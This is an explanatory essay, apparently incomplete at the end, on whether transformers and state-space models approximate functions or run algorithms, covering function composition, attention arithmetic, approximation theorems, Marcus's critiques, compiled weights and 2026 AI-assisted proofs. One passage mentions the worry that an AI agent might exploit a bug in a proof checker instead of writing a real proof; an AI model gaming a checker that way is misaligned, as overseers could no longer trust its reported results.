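# Do transformers and state-space models approximate functions or reason symbolically?

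## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Sequence models are neural networks that read a string of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and predict the next one. Chatbots and coding assistants run on them. One design, the transformer, updates each token using a weighted average of information from other tokens. A newer design, the state-space model (SSM), reads from left to right and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read. Both can answer questions that take more than one step, and researchers disagree about how they do it.

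In *Limits of Deep Learning*, a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2025) wrote that state-space models (SSMs), "like other deep neural networks, approximate functions rather than perform symbolic reasoning". They drew this conclusion from a lower bound, a proof that a task needs at least a given amount of some resource, in this case memory. They proved that a single SSM layer that holds too few bits for the size of the problem must get some share of the answers wrong. Their claim extends well beyond one layer and one kind of model, and it comes without a definition of either "approximate functions" or "symbolic reasoning". Whether a lower bound can support the claim is disputed.

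### Function composition

The task in the proof is function composition, f(g(x)), which means applying g to x and then f to the result. Zubić and colleagues illustrate it with a question about the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father. The prompt contains two facts, that Frédéric's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771. If g is "father of" and f is "birthday of", then g(Frédéric) is Nicolas and f(Nicolas) is the date. Nicolas is the intermediate value. The question does not name him, so a step-by-step solver must find him before looking up the birthday.

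*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) is the source of both the example and the formal task. The paper takes the Chopin question from earlier work on hallucinations, in which a language model answered it wrongly despite having been given both facts. In the formal version, the prompt lists all of g, one sentence per person, then all of f, and then asks for f(g(x)). Each list has n entries, where n is the domain size. Both functions map between finite sets of distinct items, so an answer is either right or wrong and cannot be approximately right. A k-fold composition chains k functions. For example, finding the birthday of Chopin's father's father takes three look-ups.

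A model could also give the right date without composing anything. If its training text often put that date next to a mention of Chopin's father, the model could associate the two directly, without identifying the father as Nicolas. The formal task prevents this by drawing f at random, so a model can learn f only from the prompt.

### How each layer computes its output

An attention layer, the characteristic part of a transformer, updates each token's vector (list of numbers) by mixing in information from other tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and described the calculation. The layer derives three vectors from each token, called the query, key and value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query, entry by entry, with the key of each token it may read and adds up the products, which gives one score per key. The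 softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, producing positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

Suppose the query is (2, 1), and three tokens have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) and the values 10, 20 and 30. The scores are 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30, or about 14.2, which matches none of the three values. Now make the query five times as large. The scores become 10, 5 and 0, the first weight rises above 0.99, and the output is about 10.07. With a wide enough gap between the scores, a weighted average comes very close to looking up a single entry. (Vaswani and colleagues also divide each score by the square root of the key's length, which the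 example leaves out.)

A transformer layer runs several of these units in parallel, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token's result separately. The output becomes the next layer's input.

An SSM layer has no access to earlier tokens once it has read them. It keeps a state h, a vector of fixed length, and at each position t it updates that state and produces an output y from the new state and the current input x:

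hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ + Dₜxₜ

A, B, C and D are matrices, and in the simplest version they are the same at every position. For example, suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, with A = 0.5 and B = 1, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 6. The state becomes 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 6 = 8. The first input contributes 1 of that final 8, and its contribution halves at each further step.

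In the general version, the layer computes the matrices from the current token, so what it keeps depends on that token. A token that sets A to 0 and B to 1 replaces the state with itself. A token that sets A to 1 and B to 0 leaves the state unchanged, so a stored 4 can survive any number of irrelevant tokens. A state of d numbers with p bits each can hold at most d × p bits, however long the prompt is. An attention layer can still access every earlier token, but it retrieves only an average.

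### One forward pass, or many

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one output token. The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass has a fixed number of successive steps, however many look-ups the question needs. To answer the Chopin question in one pass by composing, a model has to identify Nicolas in its earlier layers and find his birthday in later ones.

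The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues adds each token it produces to the input for the next pass, and language models still work this way. A model can use this to write down an intermediate result and read it back, which is called chain of thought. For example, it first writes that Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin. That sentence is now part of its input, so only one look-up is left. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers discovered the method in 2022 as a prompting technique, and since OpenAI's o1 in 2024 companies have trained models to produce such text unprompted.

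Whether a model can compose functions in a single pass and whether it can do so by writing out steps are separate questions. A model may fail to give the date at once but get it after writing a line. A limit on what one pass can do therefore does not automatically apply to a model that writes first, and good results with written steps are weak evidence about what happens in a single pass.

### What "approximate" and "symbolic" could mean

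Approximation has a precise meaning in mathematics. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved one of the first universal approximation theorems. For any continuous function (one with no jumps) on the cube where every input coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε > 0, some neural network with a single hidden layer stays within ε of the function at every point of the cube. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the modern form, which holds on any compact (closed and bounded) set.

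Cybenko proved the guarantee without limiting the number of nodes or the size of the weights, and he suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

Later authors extended the result to sequence models. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved it for transformers that receive information about the position of each token. *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* (2023) proves it for SSMs of several layers with a nonlinear step between them. As Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) summarize the transformer proof in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, it cuts the domain into small cubes, replaces the target function with one that is constant on each cube, and constructs a transformer that computes this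 simplified function, in effect an enormous table. The proof establishes that the function is expressible, meaning that some setting of the weights computes it, but not that training would find that setting and so learn the function.

The claim that neural networks approximate functions is true in this mathematical sense, but fairly weak. It holds for a network that has memorized a table, and it would also hold for one that carries out an algorithm. It is also compatible with exact answers. If a network codes its possible answers as whole numbers and its error always stays below one half, rounding gives the correct answer every time, as when the 10.07 in the attention example rounds to 10. The restriction to a bounded domain matters more, because the theorem does not cover inputs outside that domain.

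People who use "approximation" as a criticism usually mean that a model's answers are good when the question resembles its training data and get worse as the resemblance fades. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which he placed between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Experiments can test this claim because it is about how a model's error varies from one input to another.

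"Symbolic reasoning" also has a stronger and a weaker reading. At its core, it means applying explicit rules to discrete items, so that the result depends on the form of the items and not on how familiar they are. For example, a pupil who multiplies 47 by 86 in columns follows the same steps whether or not they have seen the problem before. On the strong reading, a system reasons symbolically only if it contains the symbols and rules as separate parts, as a computer program does. On the weak reading, the system only has to behave reliably as the rules require, whatever it is made of. Someone who holds the strong reading could therefore accept that a network scores perfectly on a test and still deny that it reasons symbolically.

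### Three marks of an algorithm

Tal Linzen, who works on language and computation at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants AI systems to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning. This suggests asking whether a model runs an algorithm, which is easier to answer than whether it reasons symbolically because running an algorithm leaves traces that an experimenter can look for.

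An algorithm for a multi-step task computes intermediate values. If a model uses one to find Chopin's father's birthday, something inside the model or in its written text should represent Nicolas before the date appears, and the date should depend on it. If Nicolas is replaced with another man at that point, the answer should change to that man's birthday. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 paper, describes a theoretical model that works this way. As the model reads the table for one function, one layer lets through only the entry that matches the value it holds, and the next layer stores that entry as the new value. This design shows that an SSM with enough layers can express the procedure, but the paper does not claim that training would produce it.

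An algorithm also treats unfamiliar items like familiar ones. Finding the birthday of someone's father takes the same steps for a famous composer as for a person an experimenter made up. If a model answers correctly for Chopin but wrongly for the invented person, with the needed facts in the prompt both times, then its answers depend partly on familiarity. The same test applies to new combinations of parts the model has seen separately, and to problems reworded without changing their logic.

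Finally, an algorithm works on inputs of any length. Someone who can follow a family tree back three generations by a rule can follow it back thirty, with more time and paper. Vaswani and colleagues chose the transformer's way of marking positions partly because it might let the model handle sequences longer than any in training. But every physical device eventually runs out of memory, and a pocket calculator still runs an algorithm even though its display has only ten digits. A drop in accuracy just past the longest training examples therefore points to a fitted pattern, while a drop where the memory is full is what one would expect of an algorithm on a small machine.

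A model can show one of these marks without the others, and on one task but not on the next.

### Three views

Zubić and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper, as Kambhampati does in a different form, that sequence models only approximate. On this view, what looks like reasoning is a fit to past examples, and it fails when the problem grows or changes. Others hold that a network can learn an algorithm in training and then run it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI went further, telling Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". A third view is that the contrast is false, because approximation and symbol processing are two descriptions of the same system, one in terms of numbers and the other in terms of what the numbers stand for.

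Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the evidence. One issue is whether we can learn anything about the models people use from proofs about models of a stated size and depth. Another is whether a model that fails on a new combination or a longer problem has failed to compose, or has failed at something else the test requires. A third is whether a trained model uses the intermediate values researchers find inside it to reach its answer.

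## The view that these models only approximate

The case against neural networks as reasoners is about thirty years older than the transformer. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* criticised connectionism, the programme of modelling minds with neural networks. It argued that the human mind, at the level of thoughts, cannot be a neural network of the kind then popular. The paper was about people, but critics of today's sequence models still use much of its reasoning.

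### Structured symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity. Someone who learned a language from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that it is raining. Native speakers never have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by proposing that the two sentences about John and the girl consist of the same parts combined by the same rules, and so do the thoughts they express.

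Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two devices that infer A from "A and B" to show what a network lacks. The first writes expressions on a tape and follows a rule: whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The rule refers only to form, so it works however complicated P and Q are. The second is a network in which a node for "A and B" excites a node for "A". The labels help the reader, but the "A and B" node does not contain the "A" node. An engineer could therefore just as easily build a network that simplifies statements with one, three or five parts and fails on those with two, four or six. They write that "punctate minds can't happen", meaning that real minds have no such gaps.

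A connectionist could reply by building only networks without gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that this is possible, but object that it doesn't explain why every mind lacks them. They also don't think training explains this, because a network learns to go from "A and B" to "A" when the two have occurred together often enough, regardless of their form.

They allow that a network could process symbols, citing the connectionists' own point that any computing machine can be built from threshold units, which switch on when their input passes a set level. A network wired that way would be the hardware of a symbol system. So the fact that a model is a neural network is not enough to show that it merely associates.

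Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fits a transformer less well than the networks of 1988. In their example, a single node stands for a whole thought. A transformer receives each word as a separate vector, so "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" arrive with the same parts in a different order, and each layer applies the same weights to every token. But nothing in the design forces the later layers to treat John the same way in both roles, and training is still statistical. Fodor and Pylyshyn also objected that a network cannot gain memory without gaining units, which changes what it computes, whereas a computer can simply be given more tape. That objection still applies to an SSM, whose state has a fixed size, but a transformer can read a longer prompt with the same weights.

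### Rules over variables

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus devised an experiment to test the argument. In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998), he argued that the popular networks of the time could not extend a universal rule beyond the region of inputs they were trained on. He explains why in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2003).

People who see that 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000 answer 1111 when asked what goes with 1111. Marcus trained a small network on inputs that all ended in 0, and for 1111 it generally gave 1110. This happens because backpropagation, the standard training method, adjusts each connection by an amount proportional to the activity of the node feeding it. The last input node was always at 0, so its connections never changed. Each output node also learns largely independently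 of the others, and the last one's target was always 0. As Marcus points out, the network's inference is statistically sound, since no training example ended in 1.

People instead seem to learn a rule over a variable, such as y = x, that holds for any x. Marcus and his colleagues found signs of this in seven-month-old infants. The infants listened for two minutes to syllables in one pattern, such as "ga na ga", and then heard entirely new syllables. They attended longer when the new syllables broke the pattern, as "wo fe fe" does.

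Marcus accepts that networks can represent rules. A network that holds a whole number in one node, with a connection of weight 1 to the output, copies any number it receives. Four connections of weight 1 would copy all four digits, as a copying circuit on a chip does. He objects that backpropagation does not find those weights when one digit never varies in the training examples.

Marcus's experiment does not carry over directly to transformers. His network had separate weights for each column, while a transformer that reads each digit as a token uses the same weights for all of them, so what it learns about copying a 1 in one column can help in another. Marcus thinks that networks still interpolate well between examples but extrapolate badly beyond them. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Hoffmann, he said that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".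 In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he described Apple researchers' results on puzzles as a new instance of what he had found in 1998.

### Smooth functions and sudden jumps

A more mathematical argument is that the universal approximation theorem covers continuous functions, while rules often produce jumps. For example, 58 + 41 is 99 but 58 + 42 is 100, so adding one more changes every digit. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Oracle AI, is the most recent theoretical statement of the approximation view, and its main example is carrying. A column sends a carry to the next one when its two digits, plus any carry coming in, reach 10. A smooth function has to pass through the values between "no carry" and "carry", so near the threshold it will either be wrong or be so steep that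 a small error in its input becomes a large one in its output. An answer that is only close is still wrong in arithmetic, and Marcus (2023) wrote in *Math is hard* that there is "no partial credit for coming close" on a product such as 47323 × 19223.

Yuan and colleagues add that errors compound. Suppose each step introduces an error of at most ε and magnifies any error already in its input by at most L. After k steps, they say, the error is at most Lᵏ × ε. (If L is below 2, the total can somewhat exceed this, because every step adds an error of its own.)

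For example, if a model has to double a number repeatedly, starting from 3, and overshoots by 0.01 each time, then L is 2 and ε is 0.01.

| Step | Exact value | Error passed on | Rounded after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.01 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 12.03 | 12 |
| 4 | 48 | 48.15 | 48 |
| 6 | 192 | 192.63 | 192 |
| 10 | 3072 | 3082.23 | 3072 |

Rounding only at the end gives the right answer for five steps. At the sixth step, 192.63 rounds to 193 instead of 192. By the tenth, the error is 10.23, just under the limit of 2¹⁰ × 0.01 = 10.24.

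The reply, shown in the last column, is that a model can round to the nearest whole number after every step. This removes the 0.01 error before the next doubling can magnify it, so the chain can run to any length. Digital hardware works this way. Voltages in a chip are never exact, but each component treats one range as 0 and another as 1, so it passes on a clean signal. Marcus compares a computer's bits to buckets that are "always either full or empty". The formula Lᵏ × ε gives only an upper limit on the error, so it does not show that errors grow.

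A neural network can snap too. Let s be the sum of a column, including any carry coming in, and let r be a common type of unit that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units are enough to compute the carry:

carry = 2 × r(s − 9.25) − 2 × r(s − 9.75)

The result is 0 for every s up to 9.25 and exactly 1 from 9.75 upwards. The function is continuous, but it rises only between 9 and 10, where no true sum of digits can fall. It is therefore correct for every whole number, even if s is off by up to a quarter. So jumps are no obstacle in principle when the inputs are discrete. Continuity doesn't determine whether training produces functions like this, so finding out requires studying trained models.

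Snapping turns any error that exceeds the tolerance into a full-sized mistake. A model that writes out its steps snaps automatically, because each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, but it can write the wrong token. If each step independently fails one time in a hundred and the model never corrects itself, it gets a hundred steps right only about 37 percent of the time. At one failure in a thousand, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. This fits Yuan and colleagues' description of the typical pattern as many exact outputs with rare but catastrophic failures, and it is a better argument for their side than drift.

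### Where the survey goes wrong on addition

Yuan and colleagues also mistakenly state that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot add multi-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. One reason they give is that such transformers can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size with majority gates. But addition belongs to TC0, and even to AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates.

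Their other reason, that a carry has to travel from column to column one layer at a time, is wrong because each column's incoming carry can be computed directly. It depends on the nearest column to the right whose two digits do not sum to 9. If those digits sum to 10 or more, a carry arrives; if they sum to 8 or less, or there is no such column, none does. In 3527 + 1475, the units sum to 12 and the tens and hundreds to 9 each, so the thousands column receives a carry and becomes 3 + 1 + 1, which gives 5002. All the carries can be computed at the same time. A circuit needs one gate for each pair of columns, to check that the right-hand one produces a carry and that every column between them sums to 9, and then one gate per column to combine the results.

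An attention layer can in principle make the same look-up, if earlier layers have added up each column and its scores favour the nearest column that does not sum to 9. Longer numbers require somewhat more precision but no more layers. Carrying has this shortcut because a column can only start a carry, pass one on or stop it. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for chains of arbitrary functions, so the mistake does not affect what the survey reports about those.

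### Retrieval and right answers for wrong reasons

Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that reasoning models are language models with more specific training and "no extra magic". Given that training, he finds it implausible that a model would truthfully describe its steps before solving a problem, because doing so is much harder than guessing the solution. He hypothesizes that the intermediate text helps the model retrieve information, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. In his account, the words matter little as long as they bring up something useful, and the model then combines what it retrieves into a plausible answer.

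Kambhampati acknowledges that the method works. Asked about OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, he said, "We are in wondrous times." He thinks that progress has been fastest in code and mathematics because a program or a proof is either right or wrong, which gives a clear training signal. Ordinary software that guides a model and checks its output also helps. A model can improve in both ways without learning a general procedure, and his working hypothesis is that most of the time models have not learned one.

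The solution to an open problem is not in the training data, so the model must at least have combined retrieved pieces in a new and valid way. Kambhampati sets no limit on how much recombination still counts as retrieval, so almost any success fits his account.

Marcus gives a similar explanation for the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude. The blogger Zvi (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities around Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and its library mathlib verified the proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He credited months of human guidance, together with Lean and mathlib, and compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over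 Garry Kasparov, which did not generalize to much else. That explanation does not apply to the unit distance proof if the model found it without Lean, as Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI indicated to Quanta. Marcus was more cautious about a batch of results that OpenAI released in October. He wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that they might be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell.

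Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is less concerned with whether a model's answers are right than with whether users can rely on the next one. "You want the right answer for the right reason", she told Quanta, "so you can trust these things". She grants that the reason may matter little where people can check each result, as with AlphaFold, Google's protein structure predictor. Her earlier essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?* gives an example. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply when researchers asked it to run short programs in an invented language, identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Its high score on ordinary Python had therefore overstated how well it followed the rules of a programming language in general. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the finding illustrates Mitchell's worry but is not evidence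 about current systems. She also warns in the essay against treating memorization and reasoning as mutually exclusive, since a model can do some of each.

Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what models can do than whether they do it for the right reasons. He has a point about a proof that Lean has checked, but Mitchell's question is more practical for a summary of a medical record that nobody will check.

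### What the view predicts

If sequence models only approximate, their accuracy should depend on how familiar the items are. It should also fall as problems get longer, faster than occasional slips would explain and well before the model runs out of memory. More training would widen the range of familiar items, but accuracy would still fall outside it. If models learn algorithms, they should also fail on tasks where training did not find the algorithm, but once training has found the algorithm for a task, familiarity should stop mattering. Small effects of familiarity would not decide between the two views, because people also reason better about familiar situations. Mitchell's essay adds that people can at least sometimes set the content aside, given time and a reason to.

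Kambhampati's hypothesis makes a more specific prediction. If the text that a model writes before it answers only helps retrieval, replacing correct steps in that text with wrong but related ones should do little harm, but the wrong steps should mislead a model that computes with them.

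## The view that these models can learn and run algorithms

The network in Marcus's 1998 experiment could have represented the copying rule, but it did not learn it in training. People who think sequence models run algorithms therefore have to show both that a transformer can represent an exact procedure and that training can produce one. Researchers have shown the first by writing procedures directly into the weights. Defenders of this view support the second mostly with what recent models have achieved, especially in mathematics.

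### Programs written into weights

In 2021 Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language whose basic operations match what a transformer layer can do. The select operation compares positions in the input and marks the pairs that meet a condition, and the aggregate operation averages a value over the marked positions. Together they act as an attention layer. To look something up in a table, a programmer selects the entry whose key equals the item in question and aggregates its value. Only one position is marked, so the average is that entry's value.

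Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues built in 2023, translates RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer without any training. Researchers use it to test methods for explaining how networks work internally, because they know the correct explanation of a compiled network in advance. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, notes that methods like Tracr still handle only small programs and few kinds of operation.

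Tracr's transformers were also built from scratch and lacked normalization, which practical models use to rescale each token's vector between layers by a factor that depends on the vector's contents. A number stored as 7 may therefore reach the next layer as 2.1. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) works around this by storing a reference value next to each number. If the reference is 1 and normalization multiplies both values by 0.3, the reference becomes 0.3 and the 7 becomes 2.1, so their ratio is still 7.

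Sah used this method to write arithmetic circuits into two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. He widened each token's vector to make room for the circuits and used no training examples. On 1,200 arithmetic problems with numbers of up to six digits, Qwen got 100 percent right. Granite got 99.17 percent right with its added weights in 16-bit numbers and 100 percent with them in 32-bit. The circuits set the threshold for a carry halfway between two whole numbers, so a carry goes wrong only if the error reaches 0.5. Sah proves that in 32-bit arithmetic the error stays below 0.15 for values up to 81. The snapping described in the previous section therefore works inside a real language model.

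Others have compiled more than arithmetic. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists projects that put a processor and a file system into Qwen models. *Loom* (2026) describes a 7-layer transformer by Tzamos that interprets WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers run. The transformer takes a program as input tokens and writes out a growing record of the program's execution.

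Frontier language models can now write such weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), researchers gave them the description and source code of a game and asked for the weights of a small network that plays it. The models appeared to devise a rule-based strategy and then translate it into weights. One network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and those leading into its second layer were so large that the units there behaved like on/off switches. The models' ordinary programs still scored higher than their networks.

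### Composing two functions in two layers

The composition task of Peng and colleagues is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose there are four items, x is 1, and the last token of the prompt carries x. Suppose also that each entry, such as "g takes 1 to 3", is a single token. (In ordinary text an entry covers several tokens, which earlier layers would first have to combine into one.) In the table below, g takes 1 to 3 and f takes 3 to 2, so the answer is 2.

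Each item has a code of two numbers: 1 is (1, 1), 2 is (1, −1), 3 is (−1, 1) and 4 is (−1, −1). An entry's key is a tag (1 for g, −1 for f) followed by the code of the function's input. The entry's value is the code of the output.

| Entry | Key | Value | Score in layer 1 | Score in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g: 1 → 3 | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 30 | −10 |
| g: 2 → 1 | (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1) | 10 | −30 |
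| g: 3 → 4 | (1, −1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 10 | 10 |
| g: 4 → 2 | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1) | −10 | −10 |
| f: 1 → 4 | (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 10 | 10 |
| f: 2 → 1 | (−1, 1, −1) | (1, 1) | −10 | −10 |
| f: 3 → 2 | (−1, −1, 1) | (1, −1) | −10 | 30 |
| f: 4 → 3 | (−1, −1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −30 | 10 |

In layer 1, the last token builds its query from the tag for g and the code of x, multiplied by 10, which gives (10, 10, 10). The entry "g: 1 → 3" scores 30, and no other entry scores more than 10. The output is the code of 3, with an error of less than 0.00000001. The layer adds this output to empty coordinates of the last token's vector, which then contains both x and g(x).

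Layer 2 uses its own weights to build the query (−10, −10, 10) from the tag for f and the code that layer 1 fetched. The entry "f: 3 → 2" scores 30, and the output is the code of 2.

This small network shows the signs of an algorithm that an experimenter would look for. The intermediate value 3 is present between the layers, and the answer depends on it. If someone replaced it with 4, layer 2 would return f(4), which is 3. The weights contain nothing about these specific functions, so they work for any other g and f on the same items. The second layer is needed because, as Peng and colleagues proved, a single small layer cannot do the task. An SSM cannot use this design unchanged, because the entries come before x.

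### Why averaging does no harm

Softmax never gives a wrong entry a weight of exactly 0, so each output is still an average over the whole table and, in that sense, an approximation. But the error is tiny, even for a long table.

Take a prompt with 10,000 entries, 5,000 for each function. Codes of 13 numbers, each 1 or −1, are enough to tell 8,192 items apart, so with the tag each key has 14 numbers. After the multiplication by 10, the right key scores 140. Every other key differs from it in at least one place and scores at most 120, which gives the right entry a lead of at least 20. Because e²⁰ is about 485 million, each wrong entry gets at most one 485-millionth of the right entry's weight. Even if all 9,999 wrong entries came that close, the right one would get

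1 / (1 + 9,999 / 485,165,195) ≈ 0.99998

Each number in the output is then within about 0.00004 of either 1 or −1. Choosing the nearest symbol by looking only at each number's sign gives the exact answer.

The error does not grow from one look-up to the next either. If every number in the fetched code is off by 0.00004, the right entry in the next layer still leads by more than 19.999, so the second look-up is about as accurate as the first. In terms of Yuan and colleagues' formula, each step shrinks the incoming error almost to nothing. A table with a hundred times as many entries needs a lead only about 4.6 larger for the same accuracy.

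### Whether training finds such programs

These results don't contradict Marcus or Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that a network can hold rules. Sah's own comparison even favours Marcus. When he trained the same two models on 12,800 arithmetic examples instead of writing the circuits in, they got only 42.2 and 61.7 percent right. He trained them for only 400 steps, though, so this is weak evidence of how they would do with longer training.

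Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, studied how models learn a single look-up, in which the model receives a string of bits and a position i and must return the i-th bit. They first worked out which designs can solve the task with few parameters, then trained small models from scratch. Among the designs with a known small solution, 158 of 160 runs reached perfect accuracy on 2,000 held-out examples. These designs included a two-layer Mamba, a widely used SSM, when i came before the bits.

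The models cannot have done this by memorizing inputs, at least on the longest strings, because there are about 10²¹ different inputs with 64 bits and no run saw more than 25 million examples. So training can find a rule that holds for inputs the model has never seen. However, the experiment tested one look-up, not two in a row, and the headline count covers strings of the same length as in training. The authors also compared several ways of marking positions and chose the one that agreed best with their theory.

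A method from 2023 gives more direct evidence. According to *The New Compiler Stack*, it trains a modified transformer that can then be converted automatically into a readable Python program. The modification forces the network to learn something that can be written as a program. Ordinary transformers have no such constraint, so researchers have to search their trained weights for algorithms, and they have found some.

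### The proofs of 2026

The weights of the most capable models are trade secrets, so outsiders cannot search them for algorithms and must judge from the models' results. Proofs of open problems are good evidence because they are not in the training data and a single invalid step can make them fail.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. The best known arrangements, built from square grids, gave only slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that none could do much better. The model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

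The model was general-purpose. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built a system around it to search for proofs. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released on November 20, went through far more mechanical checking. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function and gives the best possible control over how many primes there are up to a given size. The proof is a library of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the library compiles and proves exactly the standard statement, and reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the runs, which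 covered all 175,187 modules and found no reliance on unusual axioms.

Using several proof checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people had begun to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. He has not seen an agent do so unless asked to. His checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

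The argument is therefore correct beyond reasonable doubt, but it is hard to follow. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". By Alpöge's account, which Zvi quotes, he chose which ideas to combine and steered the work to the right setting, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

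In December Anthropic released a much shorter proof, by an internal Claude model, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A Hilbert space is a space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, that has lengths and angles. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space that is separable (meaning not too large) maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The model constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the 3,753-line Lean version, and three proof checkers accepted it. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a readable walkthrough.

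### What a correct proof reveals about the process

Bubeck was talking about the unit distance proof when he said that the model reasons as a human would. He told Quanta Magazine that humans do not use Lean when they reason, and that OpenAI had released the chain of thought, so anyone could "just go and look at it". According to Quanta, the released text is a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with Codex, another OpenAI model. OpenAI has not published the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models since 2024. Readers can therefore check the proof, but not whether the model reached it in the way the summary describes.

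More generally, critics point out that a correct proof does not show how it was found. One student might derive a proof that another reaches by trying variations on old proofs until one works. Bubeck himself said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The tools were known but had not been used on this problem before, which also fits Kambhampati's retrieval account.

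This reply is stronger where a model worked with a checker. A model that gets each step right one time in ten has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of writing a hundred correct steps in a row. If a checker rejects each wrong step immediately, the model needs about a thousand attempts in total. The checker applies the rules, and the model only has to make reasonable guesses. If Lean did this in the Riemann proof, Marcus was right to give it some of the credit.

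The unit distance proof, apparently found without Lean, is harder to dismiss. If the outside mathematicians saw only the finished argument, the model alone kept the steps consistent. Retrieval can supply the pieces from algebraic number theory and geometry, but it does not ensure that they fit together. A model might ensure that by generating many candidates and discarding those that break a rule. This would be unlike most human reasoning, but generating and testing is also an algorithm. The critics' reply is therefore a stronger objection to Bubeck's comparison with humans than to the claim that the model can apply rules to new material.

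It also does not show how reliably the model does so. The proof came from a test on a collection of Erdős problems, and one success is not enough to predict how the model would do on the next problem, which is what Linzen and Mitchell want to know.

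## The view that approximation and symbol processing are two descriptions of one thing

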